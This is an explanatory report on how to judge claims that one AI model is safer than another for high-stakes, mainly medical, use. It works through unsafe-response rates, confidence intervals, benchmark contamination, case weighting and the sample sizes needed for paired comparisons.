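# Evidence standards for recommending one AI model as safer than another for high-stakes use

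## What it means to call one AI model safer than another

Hospitals, public bodies and companies choose between AI models for work in which a wrong answer can injure someone. Claims that one model is safer than another often come from comparison studies, in which researchers give the same cases to two or more models and grade the answers. Most published comparisons are medical. Typically, researchers put patients' questions to several chatbots and ask doctors whether any answer could hurt someone who followed it.

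### Models, products and buyers

Nearly all of these studies concern large language models, which are computer programs that have learned patterns from a very large body of text and use them to write, translate or summarise. Few people use a model on its own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers combine models with other components to make something ready for use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. Some systems also have filters that block harmful questions or answers. The product is what people use, meaning a model together with its instructions, search tools, filters and interface.

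*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them, and assigns everything else to the system. The paper cites a Chinese criminal case over obscene output from AlienChat, a chat application. The court faulted the application's developers rather than the underlying model, because the parts they had added drew out the obscene output. Changing those parts can make the same model more or less safe. Many studies presented as comparisons of "models" actually compare products, so a buyer needs to know which of the two a study tested.

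The buyers are a mixed group. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the people who use evaluation reports. Some institutions run their own trials, and those without the means to do so can still read published rankings. Wicklund's *For Some Health Systems, AI Is Personal* (2026) describes "bake-offs" at American health systems, which are small pilots that compare products. LCMC Health, a group of six hospitals around New Orleans, ran three-month pilots of note-taking tools from a handful of companies before choosing one. Such testing may not be typical. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than two dozen health-system leaders, reports significant gaps in validation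 and testing environments.

### From the cases to the ranking

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how chatbots are ranked by safety. Newer chatbots have since replaced the ones it tested, which date from late 2024, but the procedure is still the usual one.

The team chose questions that seek advice ("How do you treat a baby with a high fever?") because a patient may act on the answer. They took 91 from a public Google dataset of common search queries and collected another 131 by the same search-engine method, for a total of 222 questions on internal medicine, women's health and paediatrics. Two members of the team typed each question, with nothing added, into the public websites of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama, which produced 888 answers. They replaced the chatbots' names with random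 identifiers, shuffled the order and passed the answers to fifteen physicians. For each question, one physician read all four answers, marked each as acceptable or problematic, and tagged what was wrong. The tag "unsafe" meant that some element of the answer could harm a patient if the patient or a caregiver acted on it.

The unsafe-response rate is the share of a model's answers that graders tag as able to cause harm, under a stated definition. Claude's rate was 5.0%, Llama's 13.1% and GPT-4o's 13.5%, so Claude ranked safest and GPT-4o least safe. The ranking depends partly on the definition. On the broader label "problematic", which also covers missing information and poor writing, GPT-4o (31.5%) did much better than Llama (43.2%), and Llama ranked last.

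More recent studies follow the same sequence, often on a smaller scale. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots the same 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease, once each. Five clinical raters then assessed the 252 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

Both studies have a paired design, in which every model answers the same cases, so no model looks worse merely because it drew a harder set. Researchers can also compare the models case by case. Draelos and colleagues found 80 questions that all four chatbots answered acceptably and nine that all four got wrong. Only the other 133, on which at least one chatbot succeeded and at least one failed, can distinguish the chatbots on that measure. However, the team used statistical tests that treat the four sets of answers as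 independent, which loses part of the benefit of pairing. When models tend to fail on the same questions, as these did to a modest degree, such tests usually make a real difference harder to detect.

### What the numbers mean

An observed rate depends partly on luck, because a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval shows how much the figure could plausibly vary. Researchers usually calculate a 95% interval, using a method that would include the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, a 2026 study, tested five chatbots on 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis. ChatGPT gave 4 answers that were unsafe or potentially so (6.6%), and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, gave 9 (14.8%). Their 95% intervals, 2.6% to 15.7% for ChatGPT and 8.0% to 25.7% for Doubao,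 overlap heavily.

The p-value, another way to express this uncertainty, is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the models were equally prone to unsafe answers. In the bacterial vaginosis study it was 0.627, so if the chatbots were equally safe, about 63 in 100 such studies would still show differences at least this large. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

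A large p-value does not prove that the models are equally safe, because a small study will usually miss a real difference. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a 2026 comparison on diabetic nerve pain, includes an explicit warning about this. Its unsafe-response rates ranged from 5.0% to 15.0%, with a p-value of 0.347. ChatGPT had the lowest observed rate and Doubao the highest in both studies, which suggests the difference may be real, though neither study could establish it alone. Researchers can calculate beforehand how many cases they would need to settle the question.

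### Four claims in one word

"Model A is safer than model B" can mean at least four things:

1. Model A gave fewer unsafe answers than model B to the cases in the study.
2. Model A would give fewer unsafe answers to all cases of this kind.
3. Model A would give fewer unsafe answers in this institution's work.
4. Fewer people would come to harm if the institution used model A.

A study can establish that one model was safer on the cases it tested by counting the results, provided the grading is sound. To extend that claim to all cases of the same kind, the questions must be a fair sample of a larger pool, and the study must account for chance variation in which questions were drawn. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across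 the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions were selected. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of that work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A confidence interval cannot correct for hand-picked questions, because the calculation assumes a fair sample and cannot check for one.

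Even if the sampling is impeccable, the model that is safer in a study may not be safer in a particular hospital, because the hospital may see a different mix of cases. Suppose model A gives unsafe answers to 2% of routine questions and 20% of emergencies, and model B to 5% and 10%. If nine questions in ten are routine, A is safer, with an overall rate of 3.8% against B's 5.5%. In a department where half the questions are emergencies, B is safer, with a rate of 7.5% against A's 11%. The hospital may also run a different product from the one in the study, with its own instructions and search tools. It therefore needs to test the product on its own cases, as its staff will use it. LCMC Health's pilots came closer to this than a published ranking can, but according to Wicklund the group compared ease of use, accuracy and how much correction clinicians had to do, which are different measures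 from the rate of unsafe answers.

Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on NIST's draft guidance, refers to a growing body of field reports in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) do worse in deployment than on standard question sets. The comment draws on 14 models and more than 500 test runs and describes its findings as preliminary.

The claim about people harmed matters most to a patient, but a count of unsafe answers cannot establish it. An unsafe answer injures someone only if a person acts on it and nobody intervenes. A nurse may catch the mistake, or the patient may ignore the advice. Staff may also check a model less carefully if it makes few errors, so that more of its errors get through. Unsafe answers also differ in how serious an injury they could cause. Of the 28 in the nerve-pain study, the graders called 10 minor, 12 moderate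 and 6 major. A model whose unsafe answers are mostly minor could well do less damage than a rival with fewer unsafe answers in total.

For this reason CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effect on what people do, and describes many safety measures as imperfect proxies for risk. NIST's evaluation programme, ARIA, makes a similar division. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes field testing with human users as a separate layer from model testing. Direct evidence about harm comes only from tests of this kind that record what happened to people.

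### Safer and safe enough

All four claims are about relative safety. A model can be safer than another and still not be safe enough, in absolute terms, to use. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 study of 150 questions about respiratory illness, ChatGPT-5.5 made major safety errors in 5 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9 and Grok 4.1 in 15. The differences were statistically significant (p = 0.009). ChatGPT's error rate was a third of Grok's, but it was still one major error in every 30 answers. At that rate, a service that handled 3,000 such questions a week would give about 100 answers with major safety errors each week.

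Draelos and colleagues make the same kind of projection for the model that did best in their own study. They take a figure of 43 million medical questions a month from patients in the United States and conclude that a rate of 5% means over two million unsafe answers. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the 5% rate applies to all of those questions. The team chose advice-seeking questions because they were the most likely to go wrong, so the rate across everything that patients ask may be lower. Their point would hold even if the true number were a tenth of their estimate, since that would still be more than 200,000 unsafe answers a month.

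An absolute judgement of safety also requires a baseline. Draelos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often physicians give unsafe answers to questions of this sort. They expect the figure to be far below 5%, because a physician has the patient's records and can ask follow-up questions. This is reasonable, but they have no measurement to support it. An institution also has to decide how much risk to accept, which a ranking cannot determine.

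### The haemorrhoid study

Conversely, a study can rank models when none of them has given an answer that its graders consider dangerous. *Clinical Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Bilgiç and Karacan, 2026) compared ChatGPT (running GPT-5.3), Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 on 25 questions about haemorrhoids. Two experienced surgeons wrote the questions, of which 8 asked for basic information, 10 described clinically significant situations such as rectal bleeding, and 7 contained a misleading or risky assumption. In May 2026 the researchers asked each question once on each product's public website and kept the first answer, for a total of 75.

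Two surgeons graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 5 that combined accuracy, safety and quality of guidance into a single score. They agreed on each score through discussion and kept no separate ratings, and the paper does not mention hiding the products' names from them. They also looked for critical errors, meaning answers that could delay necessary care, reassure falsely, lead to a missed serious condition or recommend something harmful, and found none. The average scores were 5.00 for ChatGPT, 4.80 for Gemini and 4.12 for DeepSeek, and Bilgiç and Karacan describe ChatGPT's answers as the "most balanced and consistent".

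None of the three models gave an unsafe answer to these 25 questions, so the ranking comes entirely from the five-point score. Gemini's average and spread correspond to twenty fives and five fours, where a four means generally accurate and safe, with minor limitations. Those five fours account for the whole difference between ChatGPT and Gemini, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

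DeepSeek scored significantly lower than both of the others. The surgeons' main complaint was its tone. When asked about a sudden, purplish and very painful anal swelling, it replied, "This is a medical emergency. Do not wait to see if it goes away." The surgeons thought this disproportionate, and perhaps it was. Needless alarm has drawbacks, but it does not meet their definition of a critical error. The data support the claim that two surgeons judged DeepSeek's answers to these questions less adequate. That claim is about the cases in the study, and it concerns quality more than harm.

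The study does not support the wider claims. Bilgiç and Karacan list among its limits that the questions did not come from patients, so the 25 questions are not a sample of what patients ask. Even with a random sample, a model that makes a critical error in one answer out of ten would get through 25 questions without making one about 7% of the time. The test used no hospital's own cases or software and involved no patients, and Bilgiç and Karacan state that they did not assess real outcomes.

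## Which cases are tested and where they come from

Two surgeons wrote all 25 questions in the haemorrhoid study, and another pair might have written harder ones or included more emergencies. Every comparison study's result depends on its case source, the pool from which the researchers draw their questions. The usual sources are exam papers, scenarios that experts invent, public question sets and queries that people typed at one institution, and each can bias the result.

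### Exams, invented scenarios and real queries

Exam questions have agreed answers, so researchers can easily test models on thousands of them, but real patients don't supply a list of possible diagnoses to choose from. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) measured how much such a list helps by giving 14 models 3,076 questions from four public collections, which include questions from the United States medical licensing exam and Indian entrance exams. On the licensing questions, all 14 models scored above 60%, the human pass mark. The researchers then hid the answer choices and had a separate model mark the free-text replies, leaving out one collection whose answers are always yes, no or maybe. Across the twelve models in their main comparison, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of the fall may be artificial, since a question that asks "which of the following"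 is hard to answer without the list.

Without answer options, the models' scores fell by between about 24 and 40 points, and the two models with specialised medical training, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, lost the most. The average lead of a developer's larger model over its smaller one grew from 10.1 points to 13.4. A hospital that relied on exam scores would therefore underestimate how much the models differ when no options are given. All twelve models answered the same 47% of the questions correctly, so those questions would not help it choose. A wrong exam answer is also not necessarily unsafe.

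Experts who write their own cases can include dangers that rarely turn up in ordinary queries. Seven of the 25 haemorrhoid questions, for instance, contained a misleading or risky assumption. But the writer also decides which details the model gets, and a doctor's summary may leave out the irrelevant or confusing things that a patient would mention. Writers can also bias the comparison by testing draft questions on one model and keeping those it fails. That model will then tend to do worse than the others in the final study, even if all are equally safe.

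Queries from a real service keep the users' wording, their spelling mistakes and the actual mix of problems. But they represent only the people who use that service, and may include few emergencies. Draelos and colleagues used search-engine queries, which are close to patients' own words, but people may write longer messages to a chatbot. The two 2026 studies that reached opposite results on overlapping medical tools also used different queries. One set came from NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, and the other is known as Real-POCQi.

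### Questions the model has already seen

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually public, on which developers report scores. Because language models learn from text gathered from the internet, a public benchmark can end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions.

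*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large text collections, traces contamination to several causes. Some benchmarks took their questions from the web, online quizzes copied questions from other benchmarks, and blogs and papers reprinted single questions as examples. In a large majority of the contaminated cases, the correct answer appeared with the question. The problem dates back to at least 2020, when an evaluation of GPT-3 flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026).

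*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows that contamination can change a ranking. The team tested four base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant, on 20 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, science and programming. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt, along with the correct answers. The team counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average with every leaked question marked wrong.

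| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment moved ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, from first place to last. It is harsh, because ERNIE might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly anyway. It is also incomplete, because a model can have been trained on a question without reproducing it. Neither column gives the score ERNIE would have earned on fresh questions.

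Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for contamination in medical exams. They showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the question they belonged to. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed the most questions, 26.8%, and the weakest model reconstructed 9.3%. In the multiple-choice test, models scored on average 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. Memory may not explain all of that gap, since distinctive answer choices may make a question easier both to answer and to guess. Every model correctly answered, but could not reconstruct, more than half of all the questions. Contamination probably raises these scores somewhat without accounting for most of them.

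Researchers can also reword the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering many academic subjects, lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 points. The drop in law was 19.8 points, so a firm that chooses a model for legal work by its benchmark score may find it less accurate on the firm's own questions.

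Contamination can change how models rank because it can raise one model's score much more than another's, as it did with ERNIE. A buyer cannot tell from the scores alone which models benefited.

### NIST's tests on withheld data

One remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) to do this. In its road map, NIST (2026) invites organisations to supply an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and developers to submit models. NIST tests the models on the data, scores them all in the same way and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. Each organisation learns how leading models do on its own task without running the evaluation itself, and developers cannot train on the questions.

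The programme is still small, having opened with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the three subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety, and all three tests involve analysing images. None measures whether a model gives unsafe advice to patients. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and state that NIST endorses no product.

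Keeping test cases secret protects against contamination but does not correct the other biases. A secret dataset from one unusual clinic would still be unrepresentative, and outsiders could not check this because they could not read the questions. A hospital can get much the same protection against contamination by testing models on its own unpublished cases, if it keeps them out of developers' training data.

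### Weighting routine and emergency cases

Even with genuine, unpublished queries, the mix of routine cases and emergencies can decide which model looks safer. A bad answer may do the most damage in an emergency, yet a random sample of queries may contain hardly any emergencies. Researchers can get round this with a stratified sample. They divide the cases into groups, called strata, and draw a set number from each. To obtain an overall rate, they weight each stratum by its share of the real workload:

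p = Σ W_h p_h

Here p_h is the unsafe-response rate in stratum h, W_h is that stratum's share of all cases, and Σ means the products are added over all strata.

Suppose again that model A gives unsafe answers to 2% of routine cases and 20% of emergencies, but that model B now does so in 6% and 10%. A study that tests equal numbers of each and pools the answers gives each stratum a weight of one half:

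- Model A: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%
- Model B: 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 10% = 8%

B looks safer. Now apply the weights of a clinic where 95% of cases are routine:

- Model A: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%
- Model B: 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 10% = 6.2%

In this clinic, A gives fewer than half as many unsafe answers as B. Their overall rates of unsafe answers are equal when about 71% of cases are routine. The clinic could use A for routine questions and send every emergency straight to a clinician, rather than decide on the overall rate alone. These weights reflect only how common each kind of case is and do not account for severity, which would be weighted separately.

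The weighted rate has a margin of error. If researchers draw the cases at random within each stratum, the variance of the estimate is

Var(p) = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

where n_h is the number of cases tested in stratum h. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Suppose the study tested 200 routine cases and 200 emergencies. With the clinic's weights, A's standard error is 0.95 percentage points, which gives an interval of roughly 1.0% to 4.8%. B's is 1.6 points, for an interval of 3.1% to 9.3%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the routine cases, because the formula squares the weights and the emergencies' weight is only 0.05. Testing more emergencies would hardly sharpen the overall rate, but it would show more precisely how each model handles them.

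A study that sampled 400 cases in the clinic's own proportions would include about 20 emergencies. On average, A would fail four of them and B two. If the two models' failures were unrelated, A would still do at least as well as B on those 20 cases in about a quarter of such studies, even though its true failure rate is twice B's. Twenty cases are too few to rank the models on emergencies, although the study should still report the counts. The risk of a misleading ranking grows with the number of strata, because a reader who looks through ten small ones will often find one in which the order has reversed by chance.

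### A rate holds for a stated set of prompts

The mix of cases matters just as much in tests of how a model responds to people who want to misuse it. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, estimated how often six models would give seriously dangerous help during a conversation, for example with weapons or cybercrime. They defined probability distributions over a very large number of possible conversations, setting in advance how likely each was to be drawn, whereas many earlier tests used a fixed list of prompts. For each distribution in each scenario, they sampled 50 conversations, had a language model judge the replies, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a dangerous reply.

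Such an interval improves on a fixed list because it applies to conversations the team never ran, but it covers only those the distribution can produce, at the frequencies the team chose. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier were generally the safer models, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 the riskier ones. Three of the six authors work at Amazon, which also helped fund the research. The size of the gaps between models depended on the distribution. On one subject, DeepSeek-R1 was much riskier than Llama 3.3 under one distribution and only slightly riskier under another.

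Results also varied by subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that Claude may be acceptable in one of the areas they tested, but no model appeared reliably safe in cybercrime. Real users may not follow any of these distributions, so a claim that one model is "certified" safer means little unless it specifies the distribution. Fifty conversations also leave considerable uncertainty, since a model that gave no dangerous reply in 50 could still give one about 7% of the time.

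### A test in one hospital

A hospital can sample test cases from its own records instead of guessing what its cases look like. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) describes how a team at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland tested six open models on seven tasks, using French-language records from patients who had consented to such use. The team chose models small enough to run on the hospital's own machines because rules on patient data prevented it from using outside services and the hospital had limited computing power. The models received instructions but no worked examples or search tools.

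For tasks that involved finding information, the team reported an F1 score, which combines the share of items a model found with the share of its findings that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find an invented fact planted in a discharge letter | 500 letters | Best F1 above 0.99 |
| Find names, dates and other identifying details | 3,687 records | Best F1 0.34 |
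| Find side effects of immunotherapy | 400 letters | Best F1 0.35 |
| Translate letters into English | 20 letters | Invented content in 0 to 11 letters, depending on the model |
| Summarise letters for clinicians | 40 letters | Low scores for every model |
| Rewrite letters for patients | 14 letters | Clinicians dissatisfied with readability and tone |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatments | 10 neurology cases | No model rated "satisfied" on any criterion |

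An older kind of language model that the team had trained on the hospital's documents scored 0.94 on identifying details, far ahead of all six models. The models' ranking also changed from task to task. Llama 3.1 8B was the best at finding the planted fact but scored only 0.20 on identifying details. It also passed the licensing questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, with 67.5%, but its suggestions for the neurology patients did not satisfy the clinicians.

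The study's main strength is that it matches the setting where staff would use the models. The records contain the hospital's own French, its abbreviations and its long tables of laboratory results. The records are private, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

Some of the samples are very small. The team argue that recurrent, serious errors in as few as ten cases are enough to show that a model is unreliable. That is a fair basis for rejecting a model, but ten cases are seldom enough to rank six models. On diagnosis and treatment, the only statistically significant difference was between two models' treatment accuracy (p = 0.03).

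The team compared their samples with the full set of records on features such as length of stay and found no significant differences, but with so few cases, this check would detect only large ones. They did not break the results down by clinical service. Clinicians noticed that some of the letters for translation came from surgery and had a simpler structure, which may have made the models look better than they would on letters from other departments.

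Other researchers cannot easily check the results because the records are confidential. The hospital may approve requests for de-identified or aggregated data. The findings may not transfer to a hospital that works in another language or keeps its records differently, and they do not cover the larger models that many institutions can use.

### What a second site adds

When a study at one hospital finds model A safer than model B, the result may come from the models or from that hospital's patients, record-keeping style or graders' habits. If A is also safer at a second hospital, with different patients and graders, these local explanations become less likely. If B is safer there instead, researchers can weight both sets of results to the same mix of routine and emergency cases. If the reversal then disappears, the difference in case mix probably caused it. If it remains, the cause may be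 chance or another difference between the sites, such as language.

The second hospital can run the test without the first one's patient data, because the Lausanne team published their prompts and a four-step procedure: define the tasks and the errors that matter; build a test set from local records; assess performance, reasoning and safety; and study the failures. It could share only its counts of safe and unsafe answers in each stratum. Ideally it would differ from Lausanne in ways that matter to buyers, since another French-speaking university hospital would reveal little about how the models would do in a rural clinic. Agreement between two sites is fairly weak evidence by itself. If two models were equally safe and ties were impossible, both sites would still favour the same model half the time.

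## How many cases a comparison needs

A study can choose its cases well and still have too few to tell the models apart. In *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, Gong, Na and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots the same 20 questions about hand, foot and mouth disease, a common viral infection of young children. Five reviewers marked each of the 100 answers as safe or potentially unsafe. ChatGPT gave one potentially unsafe answer, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek gave two each, and Doubao gave three. Half of these ten answers overstated a vaccine's protection or left out its limits. The vaccine protects against only one of the viruses that cause the disease.

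The highest rate (15%) is three times the lowest (5%), but the difference is only two answers. The team compared the chatbots using Cochran's Q, a test for yes-or-no results when several models answer the same questions, and found no significant difference (p = 0.797).

Gong and colleagues chose 20 questions to cover the topic and keep the grading manageable. They did not calculate the study's power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. They write that the counts "should not be used to infer a safety ranking". With these totals, no pattern of answers could have distinguished even the best chatbot from the worst.

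### Only the disagreements count

McNemar's test compares two models in a paired design, using only the cases where one model was safe and the other unsafe. If the models are equally prone to unsafe answers, each of these cases is as likely to go against one model as the other. Under that assumption, the exact version of the test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed, in either direction.

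When two models differ on k cases, the p-value is lowest if the same model is at fault in all of them. It is then 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 0.063 for five cases and 0.031 for six. The models must therefore differ on at least six cases, all in the same direction, for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If one case goes the other way, the minimum rises to nine cases in total.

ChatGPT and Doubao had four unsafe answers between them. If both got the same question wrong, the questions that only one of them got wrong split 0 to 2, and the p-value is 0.5. If not, they split 1 to 3, and the p-value is 0.625. The total number of questions doesn't affect this calculation, so one and three unsafe answers in 2,000 questions would give the same p-values. Adding cases helps only because it produces more unsafe answers to compare.

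*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study with 150 respiratory questions, recorded 29 major safety errors across three models. The overall p-value of 0.009 indicates that the models differ, but not which pairs do. The team had planned to compare pairs only on the main outcome, so it did not test them on safety errors. Still, each model's error total limits the range of p-values that McNemar's exact test could have given for a pair. The p-value is lowest if the worse model also made an error on every question the better model got wrong, and highest if the two had no errors in common.

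| Pair | Major safety errors | Lowest possible p | Highest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 and 9 | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 | 9 and 15 | 0.031 | 0.31 |
| ChatGPT-5.5 and Grok 4.1 | 5 and 15 | 0.002 | 0.041 |

ChatGPT and Grok differ significantly in either case, at least before any correction for testing several pairs, but ChatGPT and Gemini do not. All three pairs differed significantly on the main outcome, a "clinically acceptable" answer, but that outcome also covers accuracy and completeness, so a hospital could not conclude from it that ChatGPT makes fewer dangerous errors than Gemini.

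Of the 29 major errors, 22 came from the 50 high-risk questions, which matter most to a hospital. ChatGPT made 4 of those 22 errors, Gemini 7 and Grok 11. The gap between the best and worst models was 14 percentage points on these questions and under 7 overall. But with a p-value of 0.085, the high-risk questions were also too few to establish a ranking.

### Intervals for small counts

The simplest confidence interval relies on a normal approximation, which assumes that the rates from repeated studies would follow a bell curve:

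p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. For ChatGPT's one unsafe answer in 20, the formula gives a range of −4.6% to 14.6%, although a rate cannot be negative. For a model with no unsafe answers in 20, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 20 safe answers are enough to prove a model perfectly safe.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

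[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is 0.9% to 23.6% for one unsafe answer in 20 and 5.2% to 36.0% for Doubao's three in 20. For a model with no unsafe answers in 20, it would be 0% to 16.1%.

Researchers disagree about when the simpler formula is good enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended it when most published benchmark scores had no measure of uncertainty. He relied on the central limit theorem, under which average scores closely follow a bell curve when the number of questions is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept this for benchmarks with thousands of questions but reject it for those with fewer than a few hundred. They simulated tests of up to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.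 They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from a stated assumption about plausible rates, called a prior, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, one unsafe answer in 20 gives an interval of 1.2% to 23.8%, almost the same as Wilson's.

Bowyer and colleagues are right about safety comparisons, and their figure of 92.5% understates the problem. It is an average over models of every accuracy from 0% to 100%, but unsafe-response rates are usually close to zero, where the normal approximation is least accurate. For a true rate of 5% and 100 cases, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 88% of the time, and the Wilson interval contains it about 97% of the time. The number of unsafe answers is a better guide to whether the simple formula will work than the number of cases. With 3,000 cases and a rate of 1%, the expected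 number of unsafe answers is 30, and the formula works tolerably well. With 200 cases and a rate of 2%, the expected number is four, which is too few. The same caution applies to a weighted rate built from strata with so few unsafe answers.

Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can mislead. In the respiratory study, the Wilson intervals for major errors overlap, at 1.4% to 7.6% for ChatGPT and 6.2% to 15.8% for Grok, yet McNemar's test would find a significant difference. Calculating an interval for the difference between the two error rates is a more direct way to compare the models.

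### Calculating the number in advance

To plan a study, researchers first choose the smallest difference worth detecting and the power they want, usually 80%. If two models answer separate sets of cases, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

cases, where pA and pB are the true unsafe-response rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 0.05 and the 0.84 to 80% power. Their sum squared is about 7.85.

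If model A gives unsafe answers to 5% of cases and model B to 10%, the bracketed term is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by the squared difference, 0.05², gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 430 cases per model.

A paired design usually needs fewer. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the standard formula, which is equivalent to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (pA − pB)²] / (pA − pB)²

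where d is the share of cases on which exactly one of the two models is unsafe. Suppose that both models are unsafe on 2% of cases, A alone on 3% and B alone on 8%. Then d is 11%, the bracket is 0.11 − 0.0025 = 0.1075, and the study needs about 340 cases, each answered by both models.

The saving depends on how much the models' failures overlap. If their failures were unrelated, d would be 14% and pairing would save nothing. If B also failed every case that A failed, d would be 5% and roughly 150 cases would be enough. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired formula typically required fewer than half as many questions as the unpaired one (the median ratio was 2.15). Those comparisons measured accuracy, so a hospital should not assume the same saving for unsafe answers. It can estimate d from a pilot or, more cautiously, assume that the failures are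 unrelated.

Comparing models with lower failure rates requires far larger studies. The paired figures in the table assume that B also fails on 40% of the cases where A fails, as in the example above.

| True unsafe-response rates | Cases per model, unpaired | Cases, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 140 | 120 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 340 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 860 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 1,700 |

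In the last three rows, model B is twice as likely as model A to give an unsafe answer. Detecting this difference takes about five times as many cases when the rates are 1% and 2% as when they are 5% and 10%. By the unpaired formula, if one model is unsafe 5% of the time, the other would have to be unsafe nearly 40% of the time for a study with 20 questions to have 80% power. These formulas use the normal approximation, so they are only a rough guide for very small studies, where a simulation is more reliable.

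Kotawala also describes an easy mistake with standard sample-size calculators. Several of them return the number of cases per model for an unpaired study, and a user may try to adjust for pairing by multiplying that number by one minus the correlation between the models' results. In his example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions, but the correct number is 1,028. The shortcut leaves out one model's variation, so a team that used it would run a study about half the size it needed.

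Grading is probably the main reason medical comparisons stay small. Testing two models on 340 cases produces 680 answers. At three minutes each, a doctor would need 34 hours to grade them, and a second grader would need another 34. The respiratory team graded 900 answers, but they chose 150 questions to estimate each model's rate of acceptable answers to within about 6.4 percentage points. They state that this calculation did not guarantee enough power to compare rare safety errors.

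### Harms that do not appear

Some harms are so rare that a study may record none. If a model's true rate of harm is p, the probability of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest plausible rate, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is a one-sided 95% bound because the lower end is zero.

| Cases with no harmful answer | 3/n | Exact upper bound | Chance of missing a harm that occurs in 1% of answers |
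|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | Almost none |

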